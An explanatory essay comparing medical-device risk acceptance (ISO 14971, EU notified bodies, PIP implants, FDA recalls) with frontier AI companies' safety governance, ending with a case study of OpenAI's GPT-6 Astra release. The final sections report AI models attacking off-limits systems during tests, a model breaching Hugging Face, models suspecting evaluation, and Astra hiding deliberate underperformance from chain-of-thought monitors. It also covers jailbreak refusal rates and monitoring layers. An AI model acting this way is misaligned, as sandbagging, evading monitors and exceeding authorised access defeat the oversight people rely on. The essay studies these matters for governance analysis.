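The company's top management first writes a policy on how to set acceptance criteria. The policy must consider regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Some firms have treated a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, as their policy, but this is a misreading of the standard, according to a column in Outsourced Pharma (2020).

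The company then writes a risk management plan for this pump, with criteria based on the policy. Suppose the plan allows any single fault to cause severe harm at most once in 100,000 pump-years, where a pump-year is one pump worn for one year. In its guidance on the standard, ISO (2020) stresses that it is important to fix the criteria before the assessment starts, because the results could otherwise influence them. A firm that moved its limit after seeing a bad score, as the bus company could have done, would ignore that guidance. The company can change the plan later, but it has to record the change in its risk management file.

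Next, the company estimates the risk. It can multiply the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it leads to harm. Suppose a worn valve causes a double dose once in 1,000 pump-years, and one double dose in ten causes a seizure. The risk is then one seizure in 10,000 pump-years, or five a year among 50,000 wearers. The plan's limit is half a case a year, so the risk is too high.

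Engineers can count how often valves wear out, but they can't do the same for a programming error that only shows up when the clocks change. ISO notes that no agreed method exists for estimating the probability of such systematic faults, and tells manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them. Where nobody can estimate the probability, the criteria for accepting a risk can rest on the severity of the harm alone.

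The company now has to add safeguards, and safer design is again the first choice and warnings the last. It adds a flow sensor that stops the pump and wakes the wearer. It must verify that the finished product includes the sensor and that the sensor works. If the company rates the sensor 95% effective, 0.25 seizures a year remain and the pump passes. If it rates the sensor 80% effective, one seizure a year remains, which is twice the limit.

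If the residual risk fails the company's own criterion, the company has to look for more safeguards, but it doesn't have to go to a regulator as it would under the GDPR. If it concludes that no further safeguard is practicable, it may weigh the pump's medical benefits against the residual risk. If the benefits outweigh the risk, the company can accept a risk that its own criterion had ruled out. Otherwise, it has to abandon the pump, change it or narrow its intended use (by excluding small children, for example).

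The five seizures a year may never appear in the file. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, discourages manufacturers from estimating the "theoretical" risk a device would pose without a safeguard that is always part of its design. This saves pointless work, but if the sensor was in the design from the start, a reader of the file sees only 0.25 and can't tell how much that figure depends on the sensor. The EDPB's template for data protection has the same gap.

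A pump can be too dangerous even if the risk from each fault is acceptable. With twelve faults like the worn valve, each causing 0.25 seizures a year after mitigation, wearers would suffer three a year. ISO 14971 therefore requires a separate judgement of the overall residual risk. Under the 2007 edition, the manufacturer compared the total with its criteria and could consider the benefits only if the total did not meet them. The 2019 edition merges the two steps, so the manufacturer always weighs the total against the benefits of the intended use. The manufacturer must state the method and criteria in the plan, and the criteria can differ from those for individual risks.

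Van Vroonhoven suggests comparing the device with similar ones on the market and asking a team of experts from several disciplines. There is no formula for weighing three seizures against better blood sugar for 50,000 people, so this last judgement is probably the hardest for an outsider to check.

Before the pump goes on sale, the company reviews whether it carried out its plan, and someone with the appropriate authority signs the report. The company must also tell users about significant residual risks. The standard then leaves doctors and patients to decide whether the pump suits a particular person. Patients therefore have more say than the bus drivers did, but they can weigh only the risks that the company has found and disclosed.

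### "As far as possible" and "reasonably practicable"

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever limits they set themselves. This means as far as they can without making the benefit-risk ratio worse. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. Meeting the company's own limit of one seizure in 100,000 pump-years is therefore not enough if a better sensor would halve that rate.

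The British rule for chemical plants, known as "as low as reasonably practicable", is more lenient because it lets an operator argue that the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a second flow sensor would add €60 to the price of each pump and cut the seizures from 0.25 a year to 0.125. For 50,000 pumps that last four years, it would cost €750,000 a year and prevent one seizure every eight years, or €6 million per seizure. A British plant operator could at least argue that €6 million was too much.

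The pump company can't use that argument in the EU. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, writes that economic considerations must play no role in minimising risk. The company could still reject the second sensor if it caused so many false alarms that people stopped wearing the pump, because patients would then lose more than they gained. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* advises that further measures may be unnecessary where they could worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

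Taken literally, "as far as possible" sets no limit, because an engineer can nearly always think of another safeguard. In practice, manufacturers stop at the state of the art. Van Vroonhoven suggests taking the stopping point from international standards with specific technical solutions, or from local limits. A sample policy in Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019* separates acceptable from unacceptable risk on the same basis. Cost probably still affects where manufacturers stop, because a safeguard that none of them can afford to fit is unlikely to become the state of the art.

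### Who checks the manufacturer

The Regulation sorts devices into four classes according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. Leaving aside special cases such as custom-made devices, the checks before sale work like this:

| Class | Examples | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchairs, sticking plasters | The manufacturer declares conformity itself. A notified body checks only specific aspects of sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments. |
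| IIa | Hearing aids, daily contact lenses | A notified body audits the quality system and reads the technical file of at least one device per category. |
| IIb | Insulin pumps, ventilators | A notified body does the same for at least one device per narrower "generic group", and reads the file of every implant apart from some well-established types. |
| III | Heart valves, hip replacements | A notified body audits the quality system and reads the file of every device. |

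Manufacturers classify their own devices under the Regulation's rules, and a national authority settles any dispute with the notified body. A manufacturer can misread the rules, but it can't obtain a lower class by claiming that its safeguards work well. Inherent risk determines whether an outsider must be involved, as it would under the literal reading of Article 36(1) of the GDPR.

The insulin pump is in class IIb. If it also measured blood sugar and adjusted the dose by itself, it would be in class III. The notified body has to verify that the company's risk management and benefit-risk determination are adequate, so it can question the 95% grade and ask for the test results. It can also refuse a certificate, and without one the company can't put the CE mark on the pump or sell it in the EU. This is external sign-off, although if a company has five similar pumps, the notified body may read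 the file of only one.

For class IIb devices that deliver medicines, the notified body must also submit its report on the clinical evidence to an external expert panel, which may give an opinion. The notified body can depart from that opinion if it explains why, so the panel reviews the report but does not sign off on the device. National authorities can later order an unsafe pump off the market.

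The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Researchers have tested experimentally how this arrangement affects auditors in another industry. In the United States, companies also pay the FDA for its reviews, but they can't take a difficult application to a competing agency.

The FDA applies different standards depending on a device's route to market. Premarket approval, the route for most of the riskiest devices, usually requires clinical trials. The agency itself weighs the probable health benefits against the probable risks of injury and decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer's acceptance criteria may inform that decision but don't determine it.

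Far more devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the American statute. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or make it less safe or effective than the predicate. The FDA makes this decision too, but it compares the two devices and doesn't have to decide whether the predicate's risk would be acceptable in a device proposed today.

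The FDA has used both routes for insulin pumps. It has long cleared ordinary pumps through 510(k). In 2016 it used premarket approval for Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system on the American market that adjusted background insulin automatically. It has since created categories that let some automated systems use 510(k).

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, obtained European certification for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel. It then filled many of the implants it sold with cheaper industrial silicone. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. In 2012, a British government review led by Sir Bruce Keogh found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

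PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and in that time never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that his staff hid the containers and the paperwork before TÜV arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

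PIP's risk file described a different gel from the one in the implants, so even a perfect paper review of the residual risk would have missed the problem. Purchase records might have revealed it, because PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An FDA inspector visited the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and the FDA sent a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. The inspection didn't uncover the gel fraud, but it gave an early sign that the factory needed closer attention.

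The lawsuits against TÜV produced conflicting results. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued for €40,000. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and the Court of Cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. TÜV could have complied with the law, as the European court read it, without ever examining an implant, as long as nothing had made it suspicious.

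The 2017 Regulation closed much of that gap. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices.

### A hip replacement that didn't exist

In 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* gave notified bodies an easier test than detecting fraud by showing them a bad design openly. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters posed as representatives of an invented Chinese manufacturer. They offered a metal-on-metal hip with the same flaws as the DePuy ASR, a real implant that its maker had withdrawn in 2010. About one in eight ASR patients had needed another operation within five years.

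The reporters found notified bodies that were willing to certify the imaginary hip. They didn't approach a random sample, so the test can't show how common lenient certifiers were. But a manufacturer may need only one, because a certificate from any notified body opens the whole EU market. If a bad design had a 5% chance of passing each certifier's review, and the reviews were independent, a manufacturer that tried ten would have a 40% chance of getting at least one certificate. The 2017 Regulation makes this harder by forbidding parallel applications and requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

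Government review was no guarantee of safety here, since the FDA had cleared a version of the real ASR through the 510(k) route.

### What recalls reveal about the checks

When a device turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer may correct or withdraw it, and regulators record this as a recall. Researchers have used these records to compare the routes to market, but their results depend heavily on the denominator used to calculate recall rates.

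In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 American recalls between 2005 and 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through premarket approval. These shares don't show which route is riskier, because many more devices go through 510(k). The law professor Ralph Hall analysed recalls from the same years and found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall of the most serious kind.

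Counting recalls per device reverses the ranking. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration 510(k) Clearance and Premarket Approval* (Dubin et al., 2021) followed more than 28,000 devices that entered the American market between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers recalled about 27% of the devices with premarket approval and 11% of those with 510(k) clearance. Premarket approval is the stricter check, and its higher recall rate presumably reflects the devices it covers, such as pacemakers and heart valves, which can hurt people in more ways and are watched more closely after approval. Neither study can separate the effect of the check from the danger of the product.

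One weakness does seem specific to 510(k). A rule that accepts a product for being as safe as an earlier one can pass on the earlier product's faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) Pathway and Risk of Subsequent Recalls* (Kadakia et al., 2023) traced the predicates of recalled devices. New devices were 6.4 times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if their predicates had had one.

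For private certifiers, the most useful comparison is *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang et al., 2016), which covers 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Safety alerts or recalls affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the European group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

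This fits the view that notified bodies let through more faulty devices than the FDA did. It could also reflect which market used a device first, because defects show up there and the manufacturer can fix them before applying elsewhere. Companies may also have taken their more speculative designs to Europe first because certification there was quicker. All the devices in the study date from before the 2017 Regulation.

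### Devices that use AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, nearly all through 510(k). Sixty of them (6%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

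The 6% recall rate is lower than the 11% that Dubin and colleagues found for 510(k) devices overall, but many AI devices are only a few years old and have had less time to fail. The speed of the recalls is more worrying, because better testing before release might often have caught a fault that emerges within a year. Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

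Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch early, or the companies may sell more units to hospitals that notice and report faults. The study was observational and couldn't separate these explanations.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). A manufacturer may have shown the FDA unpublished data, but doctors can't use those data to judge the residual risk for their own patients.

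Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. A patient whose hip implant fails goes back to the surgeon, but if an algorithm misses slightly more tumours than its maker claimed, it may be years before anyone notices.

### The case for notified bodies

Defenders of notified bodies point out that before 2017 many devices reached European patients years before American ones, and that delay is also a risk for someone with a failing heart valve. In 2011 the Boston Consulting Group, working for the device industry, reported that serious recalls were about as common in Europe as in the United States. The later study by Hwang and colleagues conflicts with that finding and deserves more weight, because they had no industry client and adjusted for the kind of device.

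A second defence, concerning PIP, is that certifiers check whether a design and a factory meet the rules, and lack the powers of the police. A company that keeps two sets of containers could probably deceive a government inspector too, at least for a while. This is a fair reply to the claim that a public authority would certainly have caught Mas. It is less convincing for the imaginary hip, because its flaws were in the paperwork.

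The notified bodies that failed those tests also worked under older, looser rules. After the PIP scandal, teams from the European Commission and several member states began inspecting notified bodies together, and some bodies gave up or lost their designation. The 2017 Regulation then made them all reapply under stricter conditions. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), 51 have qualified to certify medical devices.

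Few notified bodies had qualified when the stricter rules took effect in May 2021, and manufacturers queued for certificates. The EU responded by letting many older devices stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, so some products in hospitals today have not yet passed the stricter check. The European Commission found that the Regulation had strengthened oversight, but that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate and some innovative and niche devices had become harder to get. It also acknowledged that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the safety objectives are being met.

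### Fewer routine checks

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. Its plan would change the outside check on the insulin pump in several ways:

- The certificate would no longer expire after five years. The notified body would carry out periodic reviews instead.
- The notified body would read one representative file before certification, and would no longer routinely read more files during later surveillance.
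- Surveillance audits could take place remotely and, where no safety issues had arisen, only every two years.
- Unannounced visits would need a specific cause.
- The expert panel would no longer review the notified body's report, because that procedure would cover only class III implants.

The company would still set its own acceptance criteria and grade its own sensor. A notified body would still have to certify the pump, but it would have fewer chances to discover that the 95% figure should have been 80%.

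The Commission would partly make up for this by supervising notified bodies more closely. Teams of national and EU experts would help monitor each one at least every two years, replacing the full reassessment every five years. The Commission could also set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees, which would limit their ability to compete for manufacturers on price, although manufacturers would still choose and pay them.

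The European Commission expects savings of more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the measures were targeted and the matter urgent. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one.

The change to unannounced visits is the hardest to reconcile with the PIP case. TÜV announced all its visits, and PIP used the warning to hide the silicone. Under the proposal, a notified body could visit without notice only if it was already suspicious, but a competent fraud looks normal from outside. Random unannounced visits would deter manufacturers that had given no cause for suspicion.

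Visits for cause also depend on access to reports of ruptures, overdoses and other incidents. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that those bodies can focus on the riskiest products.

The Commission has already relaxed some checks ahead of the wider reform. RAPS's *European Commission expands list of well-established technologies under MDR* describes two acts that exempt additional familiar types of implants and class III devices from clinical investigations and technical assessments. This may be sensible for products with decades of records, provided new versions resemble the old ones.

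The wider reform was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the Commission's text and added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

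## Who has the last word inside frontier AI companies?

Under their safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide whether to accept the remaining risk of a new AI model. The frameworks give no outside organisation the power to block a model the way a notified body can block an insulin pump. They differ in who inside the company makes that decision, who hears about it and who could reverse it.

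At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether residual risk is acceptable. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, they make the "ultimate determination". The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who runs the policy. The company's board has a smaller role, as does its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

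Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google's framework of April 2026 leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without naming its members.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the assessment? | Anthropic's subject-matter experts | OpenAI staff (no team named) | Google staff (no team named) |
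| Who grades the mitigations? | The same experts, with comments from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group, using a staff report | Google staff, with a review by the governance function |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The governance function |
| Who hears of it? | The board, the Trust and, with redactions, the public | The board's safety committee has "visibility"; the public gets a summary for major releases | Google aims to tell governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
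| Who can reverse it? | Nobody named, but the board and the Trust must approve in one special case | The board | Nobody named |

### Anthropic's two officers

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some it uses only internally. The company's experts estimate the risk that remains after mitigations for each kind of catastrophe, and the report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic "usually" asks outsiders it trusts to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

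Once the two officers have decided, the board and the Trust promptly receive the decision, the report and the internal comments, which show where Anthropic's own staff objected.

The two officers can't decide alone when marginal risk plays a "major" role in the case for going ahead, meaning that Anthropic relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. The Trust's approval is the closest that any of the three frameworks comes to external sign-off, although the Trust is part of Anthropic's own structure. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major", so that judgement probably falls to the two officers, who would lose the final say if they decided it was.

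These rules apply to Risk Reports, but Anthropic can release a new model before the next report. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analysed for risk, it also publishes an analysis of that model. But the steps for internal comments, board approval and outside review are all tied to the periodic report, which may be months away.

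Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one employee. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. As a check, staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic also promises to protect people who complain from retaliation.

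At least 200 Anthropic employees see the final Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance did, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The rest of the cleared staff still get a version with minimal redactions, so a fair number of employees could criticize a misleading public report.

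About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right two people signed the report on time without assessing whether they should have signed it. It resembles a notified body's audit of a manufacturer's quality system, except that the reviewer does not read any technical file.

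### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Anthropic must obtain an external review of any Risk Report that both covers a "highly capable" model and has a "significantly redacted" public version.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up to about double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

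Three imaginary reports show how the conditions combine:

- A model can do the work of the whole research staff, and the public report leaves out the main evidence. Anthropic must obtain a review.
- The same model appears in a report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic need not obtain a review, because outsiders can read the evidence for themselves.
- A model could help a small group make a biological weapon but can't automate AI research, and the public report leaves out the main evidence. Anthropic need not obtain a review.

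The third result is the hardest to defend. Companies have the best reasons to withhold details about biological risks, so a confidential outside reader would help most there.

Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets each condition. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each find that the condition on redactions is met, so the Trust could do so even if the executives disagreed. The policy gives the Trust no such power over whether a model is highly capable.

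The duty to bring in an outsider depends on that finding, which is also one of Anthropic's least certain measurements. To detect a doubling of progress, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

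The trigger does have one advantage over prior consultation under the GDPR. It depends on what the model can do, so Anthropic can't avoid a review by grading its safeguards highly. In that respect it is more like medical device classification, except that no outside authority can settle a dispute about whether a model is highly capable.

The Trust can fill part of the gap. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must carry it out. The Trust could use this power for the imaginary bioweapon report, but it may ask for a private review, and the public might then never see the result.

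The Trust also has to approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic therefore has less freedom to choose its reviewer than a manufacturer has to choose a notified body, but the reviewer has far less power than a notified body.

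Suppose the two officers approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust that day. The reviewer must receive it by 8 March, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments might not appear until 7 April. The models in the report may have been in public use throughout. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

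Reviewers can publish criticisms of the report, or of Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they leave out confidential information. Anthropic does not have to change anything in response, though it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI's advisory group

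OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area of risk it tracks. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by making known kinds of cyberattack much easier to carry out at scale. A model at the Critical threshold would create a danger with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

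For such a model, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, can reject the group's recommendation. It can also decide without the group taking part, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI makes leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks".

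Unlike data protection officers, members of the Safety Advisory Group have no protection in the framework against losing their position for their advice. Leadership appoints them and their chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who keeps recommending delay.

There is a reasonable case for this design. The members know the models, and a single decision-maker can't blame a committee if something goes wrong. Outsiders with a veto might also respond slowly to an emergency. But the person who accepts the risk also runs the business that gains from the release and chooses the people who advise on whether the risk is small enough.

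OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand information. Neither Anthropic nor Google sets out an equally explicit power of reversal. However, OpenAI's framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. If the board acts after a release, it can take the model offline, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

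In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026). It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks for EU purposes. It also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because it tells staff in advance what should make them reopen the decision. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. Both documents make advice from outside experts optional.

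### Google's unnamed function

Google describes its governance structure in a single paragraph. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, "escalation procedures", and responsibilities at all levels of the organisation. It names no post, committee or board.

When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google's staff must add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe in its intended use. Google's governance function reviews the safety case before an external release, and again if staff later make a material change to it. The function can also let staff skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

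An outsider reading Google's framework can't tell whether the function is one executive or twenty people, whether its members also run the product, or whether it has ever refused a release. Google may well have a careful process, and another company could name a committee that never objects. But if a release went badly, a reader of the framework would not know whom to ask about it.

### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

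GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold. Readers can follow the decision from the first warning to the release using what the company published, but they can't check it.

In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured the computer systems it uses to train and test models.

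A second warning concerned Astra itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, extended monitoring to every use of the model with software tools, and promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing.

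These steps were expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, and it restarted the run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model two days later. It initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

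The process took 27 days from the public warning to the release, about half the time a data protection authority has to answer a consultation. But OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model at the High threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI made some findings against its own commercial interest. Nobody outside the company forced it to classify Astra as Critical, and doing so brought delays and extra costs. A company determined to release on schedule could have argued that the tests were inconclusive. This is evidence that developers grading themselves don't always choose the convenient answer.

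It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept to its own rule for Critical models. Under the Preparedness Framework, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August it stopped only some of the work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that its new controls were the standard the rule called for. The 2025 framework doesn't settle the question, because it describes safeguards for High models in detail but none for Critical ones.

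In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. It therefore worked out much of what a Critical model needed during the weeks it was assessing one. ISO advises device manufacturers against working this way.

### The safeguards that OpenAI counted

OpenAI credited several layers of protection when it judged the remaining risk:

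- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Automated classifiers look for signs of cyber abuse, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits.
- It trained the model to stay within the task it has been given.
- Monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop it if it appears to be doing something unauthorised.
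- Only selected users get the advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The refusal figures mean that 8.5% of those requests got past Astra's own training, compared with 41% for its predecessor. The other layers should catch some of these, but the 1 September announcement gives no figure for how well all the layers work together or for the risk that remains. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole, but a reader can't reconstruct that judgement from the separate scores.

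The hardest part of that judgement concerned the third and fourth layers, because one had improved while the other had weakened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, contains the evidence on both.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of OpenAI's tests. In one, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did. In a larger simulation, each model attempted 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600, and 73 of Sol's.

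But Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8% for the other model. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI checked for this by excluding tasks in which either model's output mentioned such a suspicion, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test and its output didn't mention it.

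The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra writes less of this reasoning and can control it better. OpenAI told both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several other tests, including one where they caught every attack on the forbidden systems.

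OpenAI decided that the model's better behaviour outweighed the weaker monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. That may be right, but monitoring matters most if the tests of behaviour have missed something, so good results on those tests can't fully make up for weaker monitoring. Another assessor could have read the same figures and asked for another month of work.

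### Who tested Astra, and who accepted the risk

OpenAI's staff ran most of the tests. Several outside organisations also examined Astra before its release:

| Tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Unauthorised behaviour, and features of the model's reasoning that affect monitoring |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage |
| Irregular | Cyber capabilities |
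| SecureBio | Biological capabilities and refusals |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads |

Some of the organisations that tested Astra had little time. Apollo had three days, two of them with fast access to the model and its reasoning, and warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch misbehaviour when Astra works as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. These organisations contributed evidence to OpenAI's assessment, but none had a vote on the release.

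OpenAI says that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the Preparedness Framework, this means the chief executive or a delegate accepted the remaining risk. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not name that person or say whether the board's safety committee reviewed the decision.

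The public can read only a summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because some details could help attackers, which is a good reason in a report about hacking and biological weapons. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the framework gives outsiders no such right. Readers of the four posts cannot tell whether the group had doubts or attached conditions.

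Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limits, adding that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". By then, the company had accepted the risk and people were using the model.

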